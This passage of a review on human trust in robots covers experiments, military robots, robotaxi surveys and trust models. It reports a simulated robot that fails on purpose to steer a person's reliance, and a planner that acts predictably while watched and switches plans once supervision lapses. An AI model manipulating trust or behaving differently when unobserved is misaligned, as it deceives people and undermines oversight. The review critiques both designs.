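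Hancock and colleagues (2011), citing Lee and See among others, wrote that trust decreases when a person cannot predict what a system is supposed to do. This is plausible, but few experiments have varied a robot's predictability while keeping its success rate the same, and the experiment on robot motion comes closest. *Trust Interplay* (Manor, Parush and Erel, 2025) cites Desai and colleagues' slalom experiment as evidence that people value consistent performance, even when it is imperfect. But that experiment did not compare a robot whose failures followed a pattern with one that failed equally often at random, so it does not show whether predictability itself affects trust.

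An experimenter could test this with two robots like the hospital's linen carriers. Each would make 50 trips and fail on ten, one always at the same fire door and the other at random. Before each trip, participants would predict whether it would succeed, which would show whether they had noticed the pattern. They would then choose between watching the robot and doing other work. The experimenter would have to fix the routes in advance, because participants who noticed the problem with the door would otherwise avoid it and see fewer failures.

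If the pattern helped, participants would watch the first robot at the fire door and leave it alone on the other 40 trips. They would clearly be relying on it with better judgment, but their trust ratings might not rise. Lee and See's definition of trust requires uncertainty, and a porter who knows that a trip will fail is not uncertain about that trip. She might rate the first robot lower overall because its fault is so easy to notice and describe. The experimenter would therefore need to ask about trust on particular routes as well as trust in the robot as a whole.

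### Competence, attention and two kinds of trust

Manor, Parush and Erel's own experiment was about a robot's competence. They distinguish *cognitive trust*, the belief that a robot is reliable and can do its task accurately, from *affective trust*, the feeling that it is supportive and caring. These resemble the performance and moral trust of the MDMT. They measured both by adapting McAllister's 1995 questionnaire about relationships between people at work.

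Thirty students solved 12 visual puzzles next to a small robot that looked like a desk lamp. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one missing, and the robot pressed one of four buttons to choose the missing shape. After each puzzle, students saw whether the robot's answer and their own were right. For ten students the robot got every puzzle right, for another ten it got eight of the 12 wrong, and for the remaining ten it looked at the puzzles but gave no answers.

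The robot's competence affected cognitive trust (*p* = 0.01), and students rated the competent robot higher than the incompetent one. Seven of the ten students with the competent robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with two of the ten with the silent robot, which gave no answers, and one of the ten with the incompetent robot, which was wrong two-thirds of the time.

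Competence had no significant effect on affective trust. Only one of the 30 students said they would trust the robot to be there for them when they needed support, and differences are hard to detect when nearly everyone is at the bottom of a scale. Manor, Parush and Erel think these low ratings are unlikely to explain the result, because people reported much more affective trust in the same robot in an earlier study, where it leaned and looked towards them. Ratings of the robot can therefore rise, but the scale could still miss a small effect of competence.

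They also argue from the effect size, the share of the variation in affective trust associated with the robot's condition, which they report as 0.004. But their test result, *F*(2, 27) = 0.5, implies a share of (2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 27), or about 0.036, nine times as large. This is still a modest effect, but 30 people are too few to establish that competence makes no difference.

A larger experiment by some of the same researchers supports the finding about affective trust and complicates the one about cognitive trust. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), which appeared at a conference in 2026, Manor, Cohen and colleagues had 80 students search an outdoor area with a robotic dog controlled by a hidden researcher. Each student took turns with the dog to look for cubes bearing the symbols needed to decipher a two-word message.

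The dog was good at finding relevant cubes for half the students, but for the other half it found only one and otherwise came back with irrelevant cubes or none. The researchers also varied how attentive it was. The attentive dog followed the student during the student's own turns, danced when the student found a relevant cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was irrelevant. The inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react. Each student met one of the four combinations of skill and attentiveness.

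Attentiveness had a stronger effect on cognitive trust (*F* = 34.04) than competence did (*F* = 6.76), and the effect of each depended on the other (*F* = 12.96 for the interaction). If the groups had 20 students each, each effect moves a group's average rating up or down by roughly √(*F* / 80) standard deviations, or 0.65 for attentiveness, 0.29 for competence and 0.40 for the interaction. The average for the attentive dog that searched badly, for example, is 0.65 − 0.29 + 0.40 = 0.76 standard deviations above the overall average. The table also shows the percentage of students who expressed high cognitive trust, among those who discussed it when interviewed.

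| The dog | Cognitive trust (standard deviations from the overall average) | High trust in interview |
|---|---|---|
| Searched well, attentive | +0.54 | 72% |
| Searched well, inattentive | +0.04 | 68% |
| Searched badly, attentive | +0.76 | 68% |
| Searched badly, inattentive | −1.35 | 30% |

Students trusted the inattentive robot dog much more if it searched well, but searching badly did not reduce their trust in the attentive dog at all. Manor and colleagues conclude that attentiveness can compensate for poor performance but makes little difference when the robot is competent. The second conclusion is less secure because, by this calculation, attentiveness raised trust in the competent dog by half a standard deviation. The difference was not statistically significant, but a comparison between two groups of 20 can easily miss an effect of that size.

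Students also relied on the attentive dog more. In a second task, the dog recommended answers to nine visual puzzles, and five of its answers were wrong, whichever dog the student had met. Among students whose dog had searched badly, those with the attentive one followed its wrong answers more often (*p* = 0.05). They got no feedback in this task, so they could not know that these answers were wrong. They did know how badly the dog had searched, but they could sensibly treat searching for cubes and reasoning about puzzles as separate skills.

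The experiment is only limited evidence against the view that a robot's performance matters more than anything else about it, because the researchers made the dogs differ more in attentiveness than in competence. On a nine-point scale, students rated the attentive dogs 3.4 points warmer than the inattentive ones, but the good searchers only 1.5 points more competent than the bad ones. A larger gap in competence might have had a larger effect on trust.

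A more serious difficulty is that the attentive dog's reactions were also evidence of its competence. It danced at relevant cubes and shook its head at irrelevant ones, so it appeared to read the symbols correctly every time the student found a cube. The researchers had told students that the dog could translate symbols but was still in training. When the attentive dog searched badly, a student could reasonably conclude that it understood the task but was bad at finding things. The inattentive dog that searched badly gave no such sign of understanding. Students may therefore have responded partly to the attentive dog's apparent competence, rather than only to its attention. Testing a dog that followed students but danced at random would help to separate the two effects.

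The students' explanations suggest that feelings also played a part. Some said they identified with a dog that made mistakes as they did, or that the dog made them feel they could count on it. Others made inferences about its abilities, such as one who thought a robot that could sense a person must be sophisticated. The dog's attentiveness also raised affective trust, from 2.4 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, while its competence again had no significant effect. This result agrees with the lamp experiment and comes from a larger sample.

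Earlier evidence on whether friendly behaviour raises trust in robots is mixed. Hancock and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Miller for the claim that politeness can make up for low reliability, which is close to what happened with the dog. But they also list an experiment by de Ruyter and colleagues in which people trusted a home robot less when it was socially intelligent (*d* = −0.43). The students in the dog experiment also had little to lose if the robot failed, and Manor and colleagues acknowledge that the results might have been different if the tasks had had meaningful consequences.

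They suggest that attentive behaviour would be particularly useful in robots that learn from interacting with people, because it could preserve trust during the early stages of learning. The robot is likely to make the most mistakes during those stages. If it keeps people's trust then by following them around and celebrating their successes, it has done nothing to deserve that trust, and people may stop checking its work when it most needs checking.

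## Trust in robots already in use

Participants in the experiments usually had little to lose if a robot failed, and most encountered it in only one session. Bomb-disposal teams and passengers in driverless cars risk injury or death, so their attitudes come closer to trust in Lee and See's sense. However, nobody randomly assigned these people to robots or controlled how often the robots failed.

### Two military robots

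Hancock and colleagues open their 2011 meta-analysis with two stories about American military robots. In the first, a bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts, the medal for soldiers wounded in action. In the second, soldiers in Iraq supposedly never used the armed robot SWORDS (SWORD in the paper). Hancock and colleagues attribute the soldiers' distrust to unexpected movements caused by malfunctions.

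The first story comes from a 2007 *Washington Post* article, quoted in Reason's *Do Androids Dream They Hear Electric Men and Monkeys in the Jungle*. In it, Sergeant Michael Maxson explains why his unit always wanted the same robot as its main one. He said it got the job done and kept working after bombs went off in front of it. It once broke down during a mission, and an explosion destroyed the robot the unit sent in its place. Maxson said it was "like he shut down because he knew something bad would happen."

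In the experiments, a failure usually lowered people's opinion of a robot, but here a breakdown improved the robot's reputation because the outcome was good. Maxson may have been half joking, and the medals show affection at least as much as trust. The unit's preference for this robot is better evidence of trust, because they were choosing a robot for dangerous work.

Even so, the robot may have been no better than the others. According to the Tufts Journal (2010), the US military had sent some 3,000 Talons to Iraq. Suppose they were all identical, with a 5 per cent chance of trouble on each mission. After 40 missions, about 385 of them (3,000 × 0.95⁴⁰) would still have a perfect record, and their units might well think them special. A journalist is also more likely to hear about one of these robots than about one that a bomb destroyed on its second mission.

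The SWORDS story is less accurate. Hancock and colleagues took it from *Recommended Roles For Uninhabited Team Members Within Mixed-Initiative Combat Teams* (Ogreten, Lackey and Nicholson, 2010), a conference paper about which jobs to give machines. Reports from 2008 give a different account. Magnuson wrote in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that the three robots in Iraq were in fixed positions behind sandbags because senior Army leaders were uneasy about sending them on combat missions. Kevin Fahey, who was in charge of the Army's ground combat systems, said that the turret had moved without a command, though the gun had never fired by itself, and that "everybody lost confidence in it".

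*Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010) quotes an Army project manager who said that the 3rd Infantry Division had used SWORDS for surveillance and guard duty, but had not used the gun in combat. Senior leaders seem to have decided to restrict the robots. Fahey's "everybody" may include the soldiers who operated SWORDS, but none of these reports quotes an operator.

The facts about the unexpected movements are less clear. After *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled SWORDS off the battlefield because its gun moved, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) embellished this into a story that the robots had apparently tried to aim at their own side. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) then quoted an email from Fahey saying the robots were still deployed. A spokeswoman for the manufacturer, Cynthia Black, called the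 story an urban legend. She said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed a safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another, and engineers had since duplicated the wiring and double-soldered the connections. The third happened during a test on a 45-degree slope, when the motor overheated and shut down and the robot slid downhill.

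Black had an interest in defending the robot. If she was right, the Army may have kept SWORDS behind sandbags partly because of faults that engineers had already repaired, which would be undertrust if the repairs worked. If the turret moved again in Iraq, the caution was sensible. Fahey also gave a separate reason for caution, saying that the Army had rushed the robot's development and skipped thorough engineering.

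Gilmore (2006) explains in *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* that SWORDS was a modified Talon. According to Lemonodor's blog post *SWORDS* (2007), the machines sometimes spun out of control. This was an annoyance during bomb disposal, but it could have been dangerous in a firefight. Soldiers could therefore be right to depend on a Talon and commanders right to hold back SWORDS, even if both robots failed equally often. This fits Rossi and colleagues' finding about the severity of errors.

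Both machines were also remotely controlled, so people had to trust them to follow an operator's commands. The stories are therefore weak evidence about trust in a robot that makes its own decisions.

Robots already in use offer evidence about reputation that experiments cannot provide when each participant meets an unfamiliar robot. Hancock and colleagues mention military robots that never came "out of the box", often because they had a bad reputation or looked complicated. Fahey feared that one serious accident could stop the Army from fielding any armed robot for 10 to 20 years.

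### People who have ridden in driverless cars

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, make their own decisions, and Waymo and other companies have put them on public roads in several American cities. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 71 per cent would be uncomfortable riding in one. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* (2026) surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March and found that 7 per cent had ridden in one. Both surveys, and an earlier study by the consumer research company JD Power (2024), found large differences between people who had ridden in one and people who had not.

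| Survey | Attitude to riding in a driverless car | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Extremely or very comfortable | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power | Confident | 76% | 20% |

Batur and Pendyala write that nothing matters more for comfort than first-hand experience, but people who already feel comfortable are more likely to take a ride. In their survey, 24.7 per cent of all adults felt comfortable riding alone, compared with 72 per cent of the 7 per cent who had ridden. If riding changed nobody's mind, about 20 per cent of comfortable people must have ridden (0.72 × 0.07 / 0.247), compared with 2.6 per cent of everyone else (0.28 × 0.07 / 0.753). Self-selection could therefore explain the whole difference only if comfortable people were about eight times as likely to ride.

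That ratio is large but not implausible, since people who fear driverless cars rarely order one. Ratios between other groups in the survey were similar. Among people aged 25 to 44, 12.8 per cent had ridden in one, compared with 1.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The figure was 18.1 per cent for people with graduate degrees and 3.1 per cent for those with some college education or an associate degree. Self-selection could therefore account for most or all of the difference in comfort.

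Asking riders how their own trust changed avoids part of this problem. JD Power (2023) found that 47 per cent of riders gained trust during a ride, and CBT News reports that another 51 per cent kept the high trust they already had, leaving about 2 per cent who did neither. These riders may have misremembered their earlier attitudes. JD Power also describes them as early adopters of new technology, and more nervous people might react differently. Still, the fact that nearly half of riders reported gaining trust suggests that a smooth ride can increase it.

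The 2024 study also looked at people who lived in a city with robotaxis but had not ridden in one. Of these, 34 per cent were confident, compared with 20 per cent of non-riders in general. The difference cannot be due to confident people choosing to ride, because this group had not ridden. That choice probably lowers the 34 per cent figure, since the keenest residents have become riders and are excluded from it. But companies choose where to operate, and people in those cities may have been more willing to accept robotaxis from the start.

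Riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, yet they were just as likely to want a way to take manual control if something went wrong. Three-quarters of all adults wanted this. Wanting control is therefore a poor sign of distrust, and this is a reason to be cautious about experiments that measure trust by counting takeovers.

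### Trust and crash rates

The best independent evidence on how safely these cars drive comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit research organisation. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Austin. The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, but the sample there was small.

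Public attitudes do not seem to reflect this record. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed were sceptical about the safety of services such as Waymo. Only 5 per cent had recently used one.

This looks like undertrust, and for Waymo it probably is, but its extent is hard to judge because the surveys and the crash study measure different things. Most surveys ask about driverless cars in general, while the 68 per cent figure applies to one company's cars. The crash reports run from July 2021 to December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and the surveys came more than a year later. Waymo's cars covered 50 million driverless miles during the reporting period, too few to establish much about the rarest and worst crashes. People may also feel uncomfortable without a driver even if they believe the car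 is safe.

Their comfort also depends on what is at stake. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners in April 2026 and found that 54 per cent had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31 per cent had the same trust in one to transport children. The vehicle is just as likely to crash on either trip. These answers make sense if trust depends on how serious a failure would be as well as how often failures happen. A single figure for trust in driverless cars therefore doesn't show how trust varies with the task.

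Riding in robotaxis would not teach people the crash rate. Crashes are rare enough that someone could take a hundred uneventful rides in a car as safe as a human driver, or in one three times as safe, and not notice the difference. Riders do notice how the car drives. A 2023 JD Power study of 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco found that people who thought robotaxis drove better than humans associated them with obeying traffic laws. Those who thought they drove worse mentioned collisions and abrupt, unnecessary stops.

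When a Waymo car stops abruptly, it is unpredictable, at least to its passengers. People may reasonably dislike these stops, but they are a poor guide to how often the cars crash. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars, even though abrupt stops might be expected to cause such collisions.

People who work beside a robot every day have more chance to learn how it behaves than people who occasionally take a driverless taxi. To test whether long experience teaches people where a robot fails, a hospital could log every failed robot delivery for a year and regularly ask porters which trips they expect to fail. It could then compare their forecasts with the log.

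### News of crashes

Few people have ridden in a driverless car, so most opinions about them must come from something other than riding in one. Batur and Pendyala's figures imply that about 79 per cent of the people who said they would be comfortable riding alone in a driverless car had never been in one. Among the other respondents, the share was about 97 per cent.

News of crashes is probably one influence on trust in self-driving cars. The American motoring association AAA has polled people about these cars for years. Hawkins reports in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that 73 per cent were too afraid to ride in one in 2018, after several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal. According to Automotive Fleet (2023), the share who were afraid rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023. AAA reports that this share had fallen to about 60 per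 cent by 2025, and that the share who would trust the technology had risen from 9 to 13 per cent in a year.

Bad rides cannot explain the 13-point rise in fear between 2022 and 2023, because most of those who became afraid had never ridden in a driverless car. Even in 2026, only 5 to 7 per cent of adults had. The fear may have come from news coverage, other people's opinions, or encounters with the cars on the street. The polls cannot separate these causes, and they have no comparison group of people who missed the news. A better test would survey the same people before and after a crash, and compare those who had heard about it with those who had not.

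Drivers' comfort with automation also varies by type of vehicle. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over that period but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. Malfunction was their most common worry about vehicle automation. Predictability might partly explain the difference, since a train cannot swerve, but the survey did not test this.

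Knowing more about self-driving cars has not made people more confident in them. The share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 per cent in 2024 to 58 per cent in 2026, but JD Power's confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while their willingness to consider using it grew. People may consider Waymo because it has begun operating where they live, even if they think less of it.

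## Mathematical models of how trust follows a robot's record

Polls and experiments measure trust at a few moments, but a person's trust can change every time a robot succeeds or fails. Researchers build mathematical models that use the robot's record to estimate trust between those measurements. A good model would also let a robot estimate its user's trust without interrupting her work with a questionnaire.

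### Counting successes and failures

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) bases its model on three earlier findings. A person's trust at any moment depends on their trust just before, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilises as the person gains experience with the same robot.

The model keeps two running totals, α for evidence in the robot's favour and β for evidence against it. Their starting values represent what the person thinks before the robot has done anything. Each success adds a fixed weight *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds another fixed weight *w*f to β. Predicted trust is

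α / (α + β).

The two totals define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. The formula gives the average of this distribution. As the totals grow, the curve narrows and each new outcome changes the average less. If both weights are 1, the formula is also the standard Bayesian estimate of the robot's success rate.

Suppose α and β both start at 1, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 2 to β. Two new robots, C and D, each do ten jobs. C fails on jobs 3 and 8, and D fails on jobs 1 and 2.

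| After job | C: α, β | Trust in C | D: α, β | Trust in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 0.75 | 1, 5 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 0.50 | 2, 5 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 7, 3 | 0.70 | 6, 5 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 7, 5 | 0.58 | 7, 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 9, 5 | 0.64 | 9, 5 | 0.64 |

A questionnaire given after the tenth job would show no difference between the robots, although trust over the ten jobs averaged 0.63 for C and 0.44 for D. The model reproduces the result of the slalom experiments, where a questionnaire at the end of the run did not show the trust that people had lost after early failures.

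### How well the model predicts trust

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. Automatic alerts about threats were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's ratings, Guo and Yang used the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model by Lee and Moray and 0.139 for Optimo, a model by Xu and Dudek.

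The comparison put Optimo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang restricted all three models to the robot's record, whereas Optimo normally also uses the person's behaviour, such as how often she intervenes. They also left out an even simpler model, which assumes that trust stays at the level the person last reported. That model might do well for anyone whose trust had settled.

The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants by their average trust and by how far their ratings strayed from the predictions. They called those who followed the model "Bayesian decision makers", those whose trust swung widely "oscillators", and those whose trust stayed very low "disbelievers". Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, studied 130 people using a threat detector that was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time, and found 91 Bayesian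 decision makers, 14 oscillators and 25 disbelievers. People were classed as Bayesian decision makers partly because the model predicted their ratings well, so the size of that group is only weak evidence that people reason as the model assumes.

Disbelievers followed the detector without checking on 18 per cent of trials, compared with 42 per cent for Bayesian decision makers. Chung and Yang also predicted people's groups from their personality and expectations. They were right 70 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker.

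### Why failures count for more

The model gives the effect of each outcome exactly. If *D* is α + β, then

gain from a success = *w*ₛβ / [*D*(*D* + *w*ₛ)]

loss from a failure = *w*fα / [*D*(*D* + *w*f)].

At the start of the example, a success would raise trust by 0.17 and a failure would lower it by 0.25, because failures have a larger weight. Even with equal weights, a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it when trust is already high, because trust then has little room to rise. The loss is α/β times the gain, which makes it nine times as large when trust is 0.9. A finding that failures change trust in a good robot more than successes do therefore does not, on its own, show that people give failures extra weight.

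Chung and Yang estimated that, among Bayesian decision makers, the average weight was 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure. A first failure would still have had the larger effect, lowering trust by 0.0033, whereas a success would have raised it by 0.0022. Among disbelievers, the average weights were 0.43 for a success and 6.48 for a failure.

Both first effects are tiny because the Bayesian decision makers' starting totals were large, averaging 232 for α and 128 for β. With these averages, 100 trials of a detector that is right 66 per cent of the time would raise trust only from 0.64 to 0.66. Averages can hide bigger changes in individuals, but the model may have fitted many of these people well because their trust hardly changed.

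The weights also determine where trust ends up. For a robot with constant reliability *r*, it approaches

*rw*ₛ / [*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*f].

With a weight of 1 for each success and 2 for each failure, trust in the hospital's two linen robots would approach 0.67 for Robot A, which succeeds on 80 per cent of its trips, and 0.90 for Robot B, which succeeds on 95 per cent. The porter's knowledge that A always jams at the same fire door makes no difference, because the model counts failures without recording where they happen. If the model kept separate totals for each route, trust in A would approach 0 for trips through the fire door and 1 for all other trips.

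### Order and change

In the counting model, the order of successes and failures does not affect final trust. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues tested whether this is true of people in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*. They showed 53 people the same six videos of a robot arm collecting furniture parts, in one of three orders. The arm succeeded in two videos, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. After a short memory game, people rated their trust from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 3.68 when the failures came first, 3.65 when they came in the middle and 2.59 when they came last.

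Rossi and colleagues found that errors at the start of an interaction damaged trust more than later ones, so recent outcomes do not always matter most. The results may differ because Luebbers and colleagues asked people to remember a short series of videos they had just watched, and the last ones were probably the easiest to recall.

The counting model also responds slowly when a robot changes. Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability is constant, which makes old outcomes as informative as new ones, and they name this assumption as a limitation. Old outcomes can mislead if engineers have repaired the robot, or if it is wearing out or still learning. After its two early failures, Robot D would need 44 successes in a row to bring trust up to 0.9. The delay is more dangerous when a robot gets worse. After 100 straight successes, trust would take 50 straight failures to fall to 0.5.

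A simple remedy is to shrink both totals before adding each new outcome, for example by multiplying them by 0.8. Trust after ten jobs is then 0.67 for C and 0.86 for D, whose failures came earlier. D needs ten successes instead of 44 to reach 0.9, and after 100 successes, two failures are enough to bring trust below 0.5.

But with this rule, trust never settles. A single failure cuts it from almost 1 to about two-thirds, whether the person has seen 20 successes or 2,000. The counting model does better. It predicts that one more failure will lower trust by only 0.003 for a porter who has watched 500 deliveries by a robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A sensible porter would probably count most of the time and discard old evidence when she had reason to think the robot had changed, such as after a repair, but neither rule allows for that.

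Several recent models give old evidence less weight. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which concerns AI assistants, includes one estimate based only on the last five answers and another that blends each new outcome with the previous estimate. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) adds a discount factor to the Beta model and updates the trust estimate 20 times during each job. The researchers tested this model on a robot arm that carried tiles. Over five jobs, the model's error averaged 4.6 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for their reconstruction of Guo and Yang's model.

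The study had only one participant, so it provides very little evidence. Dagdanov and colleagues write that the influence of early interactions fades, but their printed formula keeps the previous total in full and adds older totals to it, which would make early evidence count for more.

### Trust as a hidden state

A robot can also use a model of trust to decide what to do next. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) treats trust as a hidden state, which the robot cannot observe but can infer from what the person does. The robot assigns a probability to each of seven levels of trust, revises these probabilities when the person lets it proceed or steps in, and plans its actions accordingly. Engineers call this kind of planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

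The task was to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. As the robot reached for each object, the person could let it continue or take the object herself, but taking it scored nothing.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | +1 | 0 | none |
| Can | +2 | −4 | 67% |
| Wine glass | +3 | −9 | 75% |

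The last column follows from the scores. For the glass, the expected score, 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*), is zero when *p* is 0.75. Someone who thinks the robot has a 70 per cent chance of success should therefore let it take the can but not the glass. Unlike a trust score alone, the model can represent this effect of the stakes on reliance.

Chen and colleagues used ratings from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online to estimate how trust changes. In the fitted model, trust after each outcome is a multiple of current trust plus a constant, with some random variation. The multiplier and the constant both depend on the object and the outcome. Successes raised trust most when it was low, and failures lowered it most when it was high.

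They then compared a robot that used this model with one that ignored trust. The latter reached for the glass first because it was worth the most, while the former began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Among 20 people working with a real robot, the trust-based strategy reduced interventions by 71 per cent for the glass and eliminated them for the can. In an online test with 201 people, the reductions were 31 and 54 per cent respectively. The robot always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two strategies, so the benefit seems to have come more from the order of the objects than from greater trust overall.

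Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90 per cent of the time and could fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would intervene. If she did not, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would take the glass herself. This strategy scored better than one that maximised trust (−1.36 against −1.65), which shows that more trust is not always better for the team. But the person would make the right decision about the glass for a bad reason, because she would also think the robot could not lift bottles. The model represents trust as a single number, so the robot cannot lower her trust in its handling of glass without lowering her trust in its handling of the other objects.

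The model also uses that number to represent the person's whole history with the robot. Two people with the same level of trust therefore respond to a failure in the same way, even if one has seen the robot do three jobs and the other 300. The model captures gradual change and the effect of stakes, but not how trust becomes more stable with experience. Like Guo and Yang's model, it assumes that the robot's abilities stay the same.

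Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, reduced the hidden state to two levels, high and low. Sixteen people managed 60 simulated medicine deliveries each, and for every delivery they could send a robot alone or drive it by remote control. Robots sent alone succeeded 75 per cent of the time and gave a reason whenever they failed. The team estimated these probabilities from people's choices:

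| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then a denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

This model also predicts more trust in robots whose failures are further in the past, because only the current state matters. The team estimated that people had a 6 per cent chance of starting with high trust. If Robots C and D apologised after each failure and the person always sent them alone, the chance of high trust after ten jobs would be 69 per cent for C and 86 per cent for D.

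High trust was a mistake in this experiment, because people would have scored more by always driving the robot themselves. Driving it by hand earned 30 points. Sending it alone earned 50 if the delivery succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, which averages 12.5 points at 75 per cent reliability. Denials were best at preserving high trust, so they kept people choosing the lower-scoring option.

### Adding predictability

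All these models depend on whether the robot succeeds, but not on whether the person could foresee what it would do. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) adds the person's expectations. In its model, a supervisor may watch the robot and stop it if its plan looks wrong to her. The robot can follow the plan she expects, a more efficient one that would surprise her, or a compromise. It can start with expected plans to build trust, then switch to more efficient ones when she watches less. The model assumes that the robot understands the task correctly. If it does not, its most surprising behaviour will happen when nobody is checking.

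Predictability can also disadvantage a robot. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) note that human drivers may refuse to let a self-driving car merge if they have learned that it always gives way. Earlier controllers avoided this by making the car unpredictable. BAIT instead estimates how assertive the other driver thinks the car is, giving recent encounters more weight, and balances influencing that driver against behaving transparently. It performed about as well as the unpredictable controllers, and people trusted it significantly more. This is some evidence that predictability raises trust, although the controllers also differed in other ways.

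The clearest model of how people learn a pattern of failures comes from research on AI advice. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right, using only the confidence score it gave with each answer. The model has one number for a person's baseline trust and another for how much the person relies on the confidence score. After each answer, both numbers change in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was, and they can change at different rates after right and wrong answers.

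The AI was right half the time throughout. When its more confident answers were more likely to be right, people's judgements improved from 62 per cent correct in the first ten trials to 86 per cent in the last ten. When its more confident answers were more likely to be wrong, they reached only 69 per cent, and 44 per cent of them learned little or nothing of the pattern. The AI became more predictable to most people without becoming more reliable. A similar model could describe a porter learning about Robot A, using the route to the fire door instead of the confidence score.

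## The case for studying trust in reinforcement-learning systems separately

Most models of trust assume that a robot's ability stays the same. Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues from DeepMind and the University of Alberta studied software whose ability changed within minutes, while a person was using it. Their 2021 paper, *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, argues that trust in such systems needs its own research.

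They illustrate the problem with a wristwatch. If a watch has kept good time so far, its owner has good reason to keep trusting it, and if it starts to run wrong, she soon stops. Now suppose the watch has to learn, while she wears it, to predict events that recur at irregular intervals. Its accuracy this morning is then a less reliable guide to its accuracy this afternoon.

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

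1. Trust in an autonomous system depends greatly on system-specific factors such as its behaviour, predictability and failure rate.
2. RL systems that learn in use differ from other machine learning in these factors.
3. Researchers therefore need to study trust in them directly, because they cannot read it off from work on other machine learning.

Brenneis and colleagues cite the 2011 meta-analysis to support the first premise and leave the second partly implicit. They write that most machine-learning systems stop learning once in use, and that their own algorithm differs because it learns continually. They add that earlier research on people and continually learning systems had focused mostly on how the machine learns from human signals, and less on how people respond.

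### Whether trust depends on the system

The meta-analysis supports the category of system-specific factors better than the three examples, since it lists almost no effects under failure rate or predictability. The argument can still hold, because it only requires that something about the system affects trust. The word "greatly" is harder to defend, since Yu's pooled experiments on AI showed only a weak link between performance and trust.

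Hancock and colleagues suggested starting by assuming that trust in robots and trust in other automation are fundamentally similar, and revising that assumption if evidence of a difference appeared. Applied to RL, this policy would mean using existing research on machine learning until someone found a reason not to.

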